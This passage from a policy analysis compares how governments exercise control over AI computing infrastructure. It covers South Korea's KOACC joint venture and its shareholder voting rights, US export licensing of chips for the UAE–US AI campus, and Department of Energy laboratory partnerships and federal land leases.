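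Investors often accept a minority stake, and sometimes they guarantee a partner's money. The Korean terms combined the two, so the minority side insured the majority owner against the results of decisions that the majority owner could make over the minority's objections.

### Other explanations for the failed tenders

The first tender closed on 30 May 2025 with no bids, although Kakao, Naver and the three mobile operators had attended the briefing. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which ran the project, repeated the tender on the same terms from 2 to 13 June and again received no bids. Industry sources in The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* objected to the option, to joint guarantees and liability for damages, and to the poor prospect of profit.

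Weak expected revenue could explain the result even if the ownership terms played no part. The centre was meant for users who could not afford commercial prices, and nobody could promise that demand would last. The chip quota weakened the revenue outlook further, because most AI software is written for Nvidia's processors. Kim (2026) points out in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that moving established work to a less mature chip can require extensive code changes, which customers had not planned to pay for.

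Politics may also have contributed. South Korea elected a new president on 3 June, between the two deadlines, and some companies reportedly preferred to wait for the new government's AI policy. The second tender closed ten days after the election, too soon to test that explanation. Baek Eun-kyung, a professor at Ewha Womans University, told 비즈한국 that the country also lacked the people and technology to run large computing centres.

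Under the February plan, any of the ₩2.5 trillion in state-backed loans that the centre did not use would go to companies that built AI infrastructure on their own. A large cloud company might therefore get cheap public credit without accepting a public majority shareholder, although it could not know how much would be left.

Some evidence suggests that ownership and risk mattered more than a general reluctance to work with the state. Naver's cloud company and Kakao stayed out of both tenders, but that same summer they agreed to install and run processors that the government paid for. In October they joined the consortium that bid for the centre. By then the government had changed its terms on both ownership and revenue, so the case cannot show which change persuaded them.

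The two explanations are connected, because a duty to buy back shares after a failure costs little if failure is unlikely. Companies that expected weak revenue had to assume they would pay, and the buyback option more than doubled what they could lose. The option probably deterred them more than minority status alone.

### The terms of September 2025

On 8 September the ministry opened a third tender. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* describes the changes.

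| | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% |
| Protection of public money | Put option against the private partners | Preferred shares for two state-backed banks |
| Korean AI chips | 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| Possible status as a public institution | Yes | No |
| Tax credit on the investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The ministry also left decisions about services and prices entirely to the private partners, and promised to favour the centre when publicly funded projects needed computing time.

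Preferred shares are a much weaker protection than the put option. If a company closes, preferred shareholders usually receive money before ordinary shareholders but after lenders. If the centre's company owed ₩2.1 trillion and its assets sold for ₩2 trillion, the preferred shareholders would receive nothing. Under the old terms, the private partners would have had to repay the public side from their own funds.

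The 30% ceiling reflects a rule that lets South Korea's government designate a company as a public institution if the state holds at least 30% of it and controls its decisions in practice. Designation can bring state rules on budgets, staffing and pay, which companies had named as a reason not to bid. Staying below 30% reassured bidders, but it also left the government without a guaranteed power to block the most important company decisions, which requires more than a third of the votes under Korean company law.

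### From a single bid to a building site

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, submitted the only bid in October 2025. Its consortium includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT, the construction company Samsung C&T, Samsung Electronics, the smaller company Clush, a regional developer and South Jeolla Province, where the centre will be built. Financial News (2026) reported in January that the government's financial screening, due at the end of 2025, had been delayed. In March the ministry named the consortium its preferred bidder.

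The two sides signed an implementation agreement and a shareholders' agreement on 11 May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* gives the initial capital as ₩400 billion, with ₩116 billion from the public side and ₩284 billion from the private. According to Kim, Samsung SDS paid ₩120 billion for 30%, slightly more than the public side's 29%. The other consortium members hold 41%.

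The new company, Korea AI Computing Center (KOACC), began work in June under a chief executive from Samsung SDS's finance side. It broke ground in August at Haenam, in the far south-west. Han (2026), in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War*, reports that it has secured 40 megawatts of power and plans to have 15,000 AI processors by 2028. The consortium based its bid on Nvidia's B200 but will decide which processor to use later, based on what is then on the market. Some capacity will be available in 2027 from a Samsung SDS data centre, although in August the partners were still discussing how much there would be and who would use it.

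At the ceremony, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon recalled early worries about low profits and said the mood had completely reversed, as 한 (2026) reports in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. If so, the government might get better terms from bidders today than it did in 2025. But it negotiated with one consortium after two failed tenders and could not easily walk away. Kim notes that without a rival bid, the ministry could not test whether another group would have offered the public more protection.

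### What 29% of the votes can block

Article 434 of South Korea's Commercial Act sets the majority for a special resolution, which a company needs to change its articles, merge, dissolve itself or sell its whole business. At least two thirds of the votes present must be in favour, and those votes must represent at least a third of all issued shares. Opponents can therefore block a resolution with more than a third of the votes present.

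With its 29% stake, the public side can block a special resolution alone only if less than 87% of all votes are present. Blocking requires more than a third of the votes present, and 29 is exactly a third of 87.

| Votes present, as a share of all votes | Public side's share of the votes present | Result if all others vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.0% | Passes |
| 90% | 32.2% | Passes |
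| 87% | 33.3% | Passes |
| 80% | 36.3% | Fails |

The public side should assume that its 29% stake can't block any decision alone. KOACC has only a handful of shareholders, most of them large organisations with lawyers, and they will attend any important meeting. A 29% stake is often enough to block decisions in a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, because many of them don't vote.

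It would need allies with a little over 4.3% of the shares, worth about ₩17 billion at the initial price. South Jeolla Province, now part of a merged city-province with Gwangju, is the obvious candidate because it is a public body on the private side. The published figures do not show whether or how much it invested. The province also wants the centre's promised jobs and investment, so it may side with the operator against the ministry.

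Samsung SDS's 30% stake is also less than a third, so it cannot block special resolutions on its own. The Samsung group can block them if Samsung C&T and Samsung Electronics together hold another 3.4%, and it would have an outright majority if they hold a little over 20%.

The public side's 29% stake may also carry less than 29% of the votes. Korean companies can issue preferred shares without voting rights, and the September terms gave preferred shares to the two banks. The same terms set the government's contribution at ₩80 billion. If the other ₩36 billion of public money bought non-voting shares at the same price, the public side would hold ₩80 billion of the ₩364 billion in voting shares, or 22%. It could then block a special resolution only if less than about 66% of the votes were present.

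The board and managers decide on customers, prices and processors, so even a secure blocking minority would give the public side no say in these decisions. A simple majority of shareholders normally elects the directors, and a special resolution can dismiss them early, so by default the private shareholders could remove a director the ministry had chosen. The public side can get a reliable veto only through the shareholders' agreement.

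### The unpublished agreement

The parties to that agreement are the ministry, its National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the consortium, according to DigitalToday. Two months before signing, they still had to settle the board's make-up and each side's rights and duties, 경향신문 reported in *삼성SDS, 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 사업 우선협상대상자 선정*.

The government has announced the capital and a general promise of discounts and vouchers for smaller companies, startups and universities, but it has not released the full agreement. Kim, writing in July 2026, lists the undisclosed terms as the number of public directors, the decisions that need their consent, any protection against dilution, the treatment of contracts with consortium members, and the capacity that must remain available to public-interest users. Kim adds that the agreement may still contain strong protections, since their absence from a press release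 does not prove that the negotiators left them out.

The public stake in KOACC could soon be diluted. Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday* reports a plan to expand the centre from 15,000 to 50,000 processors by 2030 and to double its power supply. NVIDIA (2025), by contrast, described more than 50,000 government processors spread over the centre and several private clouds. If the centre alone is to hold 50,000 processors, KOACC will need far more money. If it doubled its capital to ₩800 billion with private money alone, the public stake would fall to 14.5%. To keep the stake at 29%, public investors would have to contribute another ₩116 billion.

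Contracts with shareholders are a more immediate concern. The consortium includes companies that sell construction, chips, cloud services and network connections, all of which KOACC needs. The early service in 2027 will run in a data centre owned by Samsung SDS, the largest shareholder, and KOACC will presumably pay it for the space. Such deals can be sensible, because the members joined forces to combine these skills. But an inflated price would move money from all the shareholders, including the public ones, to one of them. Korean law requires two thirds of a company's directors to approve its contracts with a major shareholder, so the number of public directors matters here too.

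The promised discounts are worth little without reserved capacity and a fixed reference price. With a 30% discount, for example, a university would pay ₩2,800 an hour at a list price of ₩4,000, but ₩4,200 if commercial demand rose and KOACC raised the list price to ₩6,000. The September terms let the private side set prices, so only the agreements could prevent this. The university also could not use its discount if commercial customers had booked every processor.

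Kim argues that the ministry could publish the number of public directors, the types of decision that need consent and the form of the capacity obligation, while keeping prices and valuations confidential. The argument is persuasive because the EU has published the equivalent rules for its gigafactories without visible harm to its negotiating position, and a competitor would learn little from the number of seats on KOACC's board.

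The state may have more influence as a lender than as a shareholder. Its ₩116 billion shareholding is less than 5% of the centre's cost, whereas the third tender offered up to ₩2.5 trillion in state-backed loans. Lenders commonly forbid borrowers to sell important assets or change owners without their consent. These clauses protect repayment, however, so a lender would have no reason to object if the centre turned away startups in favour of richer customers.

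### Processors that the state buys itself

While the centre's tenders were failing, the government began buying processors directly and placing them with private cloud companies. Kim gives figures for two rounds, based on ministry announcements.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 13,136 | 9,704 |
| For government use | 10,456 (80%) | 6,376 (66%) |
| For the cloud companies | 2,680 (20%) | 3,328 (34%) |
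| Cost | ₩1.46 trillion | ₩2.08 trillion |
| Cloud companies | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice Group |

The first round's entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), lists the same three companies and the same cost for about 13,000 processors.

The cloud companies house, power and maintain the government's processors, and in return they receive others for their own business. If the 2025 budget is spread evenly over the processors, each cost about ₩111 million, and the companies' 2,680 were worth almost ₩300 billion. Their share rose to a third in 2026, but the government kept all 2,016 of the newest model, Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Kim notes that the ministry has not published a comparison of the companies' allocation with the cost of their services, so it is hard to say whether the arrangement is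 a good bargain.

The state decides who uses the machines in the government's allocation. Nothing published about KOACC mentions an equivalent right over its machines. In March 2026 the ministry offered at least 2,000 of its B200s to small companies, startups, private hospitals and private research institutes (과학기술정보통신부, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 모집(26-1차) 산업계 대상 공고문*, 2026). It did not need the consent of a board or a private shareholder because it had bought the machines, whereas the EU's off-take contracts buy hours on them.

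This control is expensive. The first round alone cost more than twelve times as much as the public stake in KOACC, and the state bears the whole loss as the processors lose value. In a joint venture, private shareholders and lenders bear much of that loss and expect authority in return. South Korea now pays for both arrangements. It has little visible control over the joint venture, and little private money goes into the processors it does control.

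The government depends on companies to run even the machines it has bought. These operators manage users' accounts, store users' data and run the software that schedules jobs. Without technical staff of its own, the ministry would find it hard to check the operators' reports. Kim also describes how a startup given free processor time may build its product around the operator's databases and other tools, then stay as a paying customer because moving would cost too much. The operators already record how many hours each user receives and uses and how long jobs wait, so the ministry could publish totals without revealing anyone's work.

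The purchases also do not give the government an independent alternative to KOACC, because three of the five cloud companies in the two rounds, Naver Cloud, Kakao and Samsung SDS, belong to the KOACC consortium. If the ministry had a dispute with them over the centre, it would still rely on them to run thousands of its own processors.

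## The UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States influences the UAE–US AI Campus, a very large data centre site near Abu Dhabi, through export law. Nvidia needs American permission to ship its best chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Washington can attach conditions to that permission. The US government owns no share in the campus and has bought none of its processors, unlike South Korea's government, which can decide who uses some processors because it bought them. The UAE has other rights: its laws apply on the site, and an Emirati company with close ties to the state leads the project.

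### Who owns, builds and runs the campus

The master plan allows for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Only the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, has moved beyond the planning stage. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. G42, the AI company leading the project, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

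G42 will pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The research group Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

| Layer | Who provides or controls it |
|---|---|
| Power | State-backed utilities |
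| Buildings | G42 pays for them, and the data centre company Khazna builds them |
| Processors and network | Nvidia and Cisco are the equipment partners, and G42 probably owns the processors |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Use | OpenAI |

The role of the remaining partner, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, is less clear. The partners have not published the contracts between them, so outsiders cannot tell how much capacity OpenAI must pay for or whether G42 may give some of it to another customer.

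The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. In August, a Khazna executive said the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity this year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still described the first phase's progress as unclear.

The later phases may not form a single campus. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread the remaining data centres over several sites and put some underground. More sites would make it harder to guard the chips and check who uses them.

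### How an export licence becomes a governance right

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on export licences. Its authority continues after a chip leaves the United States, because US law also covers transfers between and within foreign countries. G42 might therefore need permission from BIS to transfer its chips to another Emirati company.

A licence can give BIS influence over a cluster in four steps:

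1. A supplier asks BIS for permission to send a certain number of chips to a named recipient.
2. BIS refuses, or approves on conditions. These can cover who operates the machines, which customers may use them, how the operator secures the site and what it must report.
3. The recipient accepts the conditions because it cannot buy comparable chips elsewhere.
4. When the recipient wants more chips, BIS can check whether it kept its promises before approving the next order.

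BIS's power to withhold chip deliveries resembles a reserved matter, but BIS can obtain it without the owner's agreement. The power is strongest while the recipient still needs most of its chips. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 1-gigawatt cluster needs about 500,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. At that rate, filling the cluster would take five years, giving BIS many opportunities to withhold a delivery.

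In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On the same assumption, these would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not spell them out. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with G42 about the requirements at the time.

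The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery of chips on 8 May 2026 but did not say how many had arrived. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) describes safeguards under "joint oversight" with the United States. Neither government has published what that oversight involves, including whether American officials may inspect the machines, what G42 must report about its customers and what happens after a breach. By contrast, bidders and the public can read the EU's approval rights over its gigafactories, although those rights have gaps.

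### The Microsoft–G42 agreement of 2024

The safeguards date back to an April 2024 deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the region.

GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" Microsoft's deal to counter China's influence. The same year, G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

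An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" sets the rules for security, responsible AI and compliance with trade law. Despite its name, the agreement is between G42 and Microsoft, which developed it in close consultation with both governments, according to the press release in wallstreet-online's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development*.

If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft would be the obvious party to enforce it. Microsoft might hesitate to accuse a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion. Its seat on G42's board is also a poor substitute for a government seat, since Smith represents neither government. But Microsoft needs the American government's goodwill to export its own chips, so it has a reason to take breaches seriously.

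The agreement outlasted the administration that encouraged it. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42, G42's cloud division, traces its "regulated technology environment" to the agreement. The environment consists of physical safeguards and software access controls for American chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the company would keep the environment even after the United States relaxed its export rules in July 2026.

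### American policy from 2023 to 2026

Those rules have changed several times in three years, and each change altered what Washington could demand.

| Date | American decision | Effect on the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | The Biden administration expands its chip controls | Nvidia's best chips are effectively out of reach |
| January 2025 | The same administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Strict limits on chip numbers, with conditions on their use |
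| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops that rule and agrees a technology deal with the UAE | Much larger deliveries become possible, under licence |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, on secret terms |
| July 2026 | BIS issues a special rule for the UAE | Named recipients no longer need a licence |

In 2023, American officials feared that chips in the Gulf could end up in China, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Diffusion Rule would have set the same limits on chip exports to most of the world. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the May 2025 deal promised G42 far more computing power than those limits would have allowed.

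The governments announced the deal before settling how to control the chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reports that in June 2025 American officials had yet to decide on the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

### Recipients without licences

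The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for most buyers in the UAE but exempts Emirati government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also exempts G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the approved list, so G42 cannot use it to pass chips on to an unlisted company. But without individual licences, BIS loses the document in which it would normally set conditions for each delivery. It can still remove a company from the list or let its approval expire, but these powers are less precise than telling an operator how to run a cluster.

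The published rules restrict few of the cluster's possible uses. BIS still requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows they will be used to train AI models for Chinese companies for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). A European company that trained a dangerous model for commercial reasons would probably fall outside that restriction. The rule also has no specific provisions for customers who rent the chips remotely. Outsiders cannot check whether G42's secret commitments are stricter.

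The legal basis of the exemptions is fragile. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule but had not formally repealed it by July, and BIS now relies on the Diffusion Rule's text to require licences for the most powerful chips in the UAE. *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a law firm briefing on Mondaq, points out that the amended licence provision exempts approved recipients only for a less powerful category. For the most powerful chips, the exemption depends largely on what BIS wrote in the rule's introduction about how it will enforce the requirement.

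BIS can also change the rule quickly, because US law exempts such rules from the usual requirements to invite public comment and delay the effective date. The July rule took effect four days before its official publication, and a stricter one could take effect just as fast.

### G42's deadline

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's introduction, if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply for renewed approval. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

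The rule does not define a "U.S. company". In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists wonder whether G42 could qualify by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. It might also place its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan for American investors to own most of G42, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but G42 has not announced a sale.

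A majority sale would take away much of the UAE's control as an owner, though its laws would still apply on the site. It would also damage the business of G42, which offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing capacity over which they keep legal and political control. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer, because American law enforcement can use a warrant to obtain data that American companies hold abroad.

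If G42 neither sold nor won renewal, the campus could still receive chips. OpenAI and Oracle are on the approved list without an expiry date, so they could import chips and install them in G42's buildings, provided that every end user was also on the list. G42 would then be mainly a landlord. The Emirati government could buy chips too, but it probably couldn't have G42 run them, because its exemption excludes contractors. The deadline therefore threatens Emirati ownership of the chips more than it threatens the campus.

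### What Washington can do about installed chips

The July rule contains no procedure for recalling chips already in Abu Dhabi. BIS can refuse further deliveries and require a licence before the chips move to an unapproved user. Its controls also cover some of the software and technical information for these chips, so it could obstruct updates and repairs. But American officials cannot enter a building that G42 owns and switch off the machines without Emirati cooperation.

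Washington could act faster through the campus's operators, OpenAI and Oracle, because both are American companies. American export law already restricts how Americans may support certain kinds of AI training abroad, and a broader order could make the two companies stop work at the campus. G42 would then have to run the cluster with its own engineers, which might take weeks or months to arrange, or longer if G42 depended on OpenAI's software.

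Stopping deliveries takes much longer to have an effect. Suppose G42 has 100,000 chips when deliveries stop, and 5% of them fail each year. About 86,000 would still work three years later. By then they would be much slower than the newest chips, so G42 would have trouble competing for customers, but it could complete many training runs in the meantime. A threat to withhold chips works better against gradual misbehaviour, such as poor record-keeping, than against a single dangerous run that ends before the next delivery is due.

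### What Abu Dhabi can do if access is cut

The UAE has no vote on American export policy. G42 can apply for approval like any other company, but it has no published contract with BIS that guarantees a supply of chips. Unlike a shareholder, who could go to court over a breach of the shareholders' agreement, a foreign company that loses an export exemption has to rely mostly on persuasion.

As host, the UAE can keep the installed chips on its territory and decide whether American staff may work there. It also controls the electricity, and state-backed companies plan the generation and transmission. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, according to The National. Cutting off the power would hurt OpenAI, but it would also idle Emirati buildings and probably Emirati chips.

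The UAE's financial position gives it more room to bargain. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and already invests in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and would lobby to keep chip shipments going. The UAE also hosts American troops. A smaller country with a similar cluster would have few of these advantages.

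The UAE could also turn to Chinese suppliers. ECFR reports that after the 2023 controls, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. But to get American chips, the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China, so accepting such an offer would make it harder to repair the relationship with Washington.

### Influence and dependence

Licence conditions have advantages for the country that makes the chips. The United States gains influence over a $30 billion cluster without paying for it or bearing the loss in value as the processors age. It can also set conditions before delivery, when the host has most to lose. The prospect of American chips helped persuade the UAE to cut its AI ties with China, and a small American shareholding in G42 would probably not have done so.

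Washington has since loosened its controls for reasons that have little to do with how G42 runs its machines. The July rule cites the UAE's support in the war against Iran, its role as a trading partner and its investments in the United States, as well as its export controls. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy go further in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, arguing that the administration gave away all its leverage. That overstates the change, because G42's exemption expires in April and BIS can amend the list. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, are right that it is unclear what the United States received in return, at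 least in terms of control over the chips.

Private financial interests raise a further doubt about how strictly officials will enforce the conditions. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The July rule also promises favourable treatment of licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm that used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives.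 Publishing the licence conditions and regular compliance reports would make it easier to judge whether officials are enforcing the conditions.

The same power is a risk to the UAE, and buying more shares cannot remove it. The UAE can own the land, the buildings and even the chips, but still need a foreign government's permission to replace the chips every few years. The 2023 controls halted or delayed flagship projects in the Gulf, and ECFR urges Europe and the Gulf states to work together to become more resilient to such pressure. European gigafactories that buy American processors will face a milder form of the same problem.

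Gulf governments may accept this dependence because it ties the United States to them. In Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calls AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Evidence from the war is mixed. The UAE won better access to chips after fighting alongside the United States, but its American-linked data centres became targets.

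## Company machines at United States national laboratories and on federal land

The UAE has some power over its AI campus because it controls the site and the electricity. The United States government is in a similar position at home. At two national laboratories, companies are helping to pay for AI supercomputers in return for some of the computing power. On other federal sites, the US Department of Energy wants developers to lease land and build private data centres at their own expense. The government's rights at all these sites come from the buildings and land it provides, rather than from owning shares, as it does in companies such as Intel.

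### Four machines at two laboratories

The department announced the four machines in October 2025. Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, use AMD's processors. Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, use Nvidia's, and Oracle is a partner. NVIDIA (2025) lists 10,000 processors for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice.

Lux is the first machine under what the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) calls a "new public-private partnership model". The laboratory hosts the equipment, the companies pay for the hardware and software, and both sides share the computing power, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. The department also invested in Lux, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025), and AMD describes Lux and Discovery together as a $1 billion investment of private and public funding. The department linked the new model only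 to Lux, so Discovery may be closer to an ordinary government purchase.

The announcements don't settle who owns each machine or how the partners will divide its time. The EU ties access time in its gigafactories to the money paid, but the US Department of Energy promises only that sharing will be "for mutual benefit", MeriTalk reports. The model at Argonne includes "industry investments and use cases", according to Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer*, so companies will presumably run some of their own work on Solstice. Half of Solstice would give public researchers 50,000 processors, while a tenth would give them 10,000, the same number as all of Equinox.

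The scheduling rules matter as much as the percentage. Suppose a company is entitled to half of Solstice's hours. If the agreement limits only annual totals, the company could fill the whole machine for six months while researchers wait. If the agreement reserves half of the processors for each side at all times, researchers always have 50,000, but neither side can use the full machine for one large run.

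A laboratory that hosts the machines controls the building and the electricity. If its staff also run the scheduling software, it can stop jobs too. At Oak Ridge, the department would have to act through UT-Battelle, the company that manages the laboratory on its behalf. Ownership matters most when a partnership ends, because a company could take away processors it owns, while a laboratory could keep using processors that belong to it.

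Oak Ridge planned to deploy Lux in 2026 and receive Discovery in 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*. Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, reported that Equinox, Argonne's smaller machine, would come in the first half of 2026. If both laboratories kept to schedule, Lux and Equinox are already running. The Argonne partnership also promised researchers immediate access to computing provided by Oracle. If Oracle provides it from its own data centres, the laboratory is only a customer and has none of a host's powers.

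### Developers for federal land

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Portsmouth in Ohio was not among the four, but development there is now further along than at most of them.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | None known | Not known | The department planned to choose a developer in December 2025 |
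| Oak Ridge | None | None | The department turned down all proposals, as reported in August 2026 |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Selected in July 2026 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Portsmouth | SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate | 10 gigawatts | Announced in March 2026 |

An announcement can come before a signed lease. NNSA (2026), the part of the department that runs Savannah River, stressed that choosing Amentum for negotiations was not a final award. In a March fact sheet, *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy stated that it "is leasing" the land at Portsmouth. But in late August, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department was setting Oak Ridge aside to focus on completing and signing the Portsmouth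 and Paducah leases.

The land is a small part of what these projects need. Brookfield expects Paducah to cost $100 billion, of which about $70 billion is for servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). NextEra Energy will own the power plant. In July, Brookfield was still talking to possible customers about using the data centre, so the department chose the developer before anyone knew who would use the machines.

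At Portsmouth, the lease may cover only a small part of the site. The first phase occupies 189 acres of federal land, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, but a permit notice from SB Energy places the data centre complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. If the department leases out only those 189 acres, it will be landlord of about 7% of the combined area. It could still make SB Energy promise to follow the same rules across the whole complex, but it could not take back the private land if the company broke that promise.

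### The terms offered at Oak Ridge

The department accepted none of the proposals for Oak Ridge, but its tender shows what it wanted from a tenant. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), a tenant would need written approval to transfer the lease or sublet the site, and the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason". The tenant would also need approval to change the project's ownership or pledge its income to lenders. These are strong reserved matters for a landlord that contributes no money. They would have covered several ways the operator in the earlier invented example could get around the region's veto on a sale.

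The terms on foreign influence are also strict. Bidders must be American companies with majority domestic ownership and control. The possible lease clauses require a tenant to give advance notice of new investment from "any foreign country of concern" and of every change to its board, including observers. The department could require a person or company to leave the project, or end the lease if it could not reduce the risk enough. The tenant could not appeal these decisions.

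Each bidder proposes a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply chain risks. The department then refines the plan with the winner and keeps reviewing it throughout the lease. If officials find a new risk, they can demand further measures without negotiating a new lease.

The department would have much less control over what the machines compute. Its officials could enter the site at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, but they could not tell what a rack of processors is training by looking at it. The department's right to approve subleases would probably not cover most cloud customers, because they rent processor time rather than part of the site. The terms also prohibit activities that endanger the health and safety of the community. A lawyer might argue that this covers a dangerous AI model, but the clause appears in a list about site security and operation, so a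 court might read it more narrowly.

The terms reserve no access time for the government. Bidders could offer computing to the department or its researchers, but the project had to be viable without federal money or a federal computing contract. The department's energy loan rules could discourage such offers. The department can lend up to 80% of an eligible project's cost, but a developer that relies on selling services to federal agencies may have trouble getting a loan.

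The scoring also gave more weight to money than to security. The most important criteria were the rent or other return to the government and the bidder's financial strength. The security plan was part of the project plan, one of the two least important criteria. An offer of computing time could count towards the government's return if the law allowed the department to accept it as payment.

### The duties of January 2025

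The government had planned to ask companies for more. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025 (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025). It instructed the Defense and Energy departments to hold competitions for federal sites and to put ten kinds of terms into the leases or contracts, as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed. The table compares the order's main duties with the terms the Energy Department offered at Oak Ridge nine months later.

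| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge terms |
|---|---|---|
| Power | "sufficient new clean power generation resources", matched to use hour by hour | New generation of any kind, or a plan to work with a new regional project |
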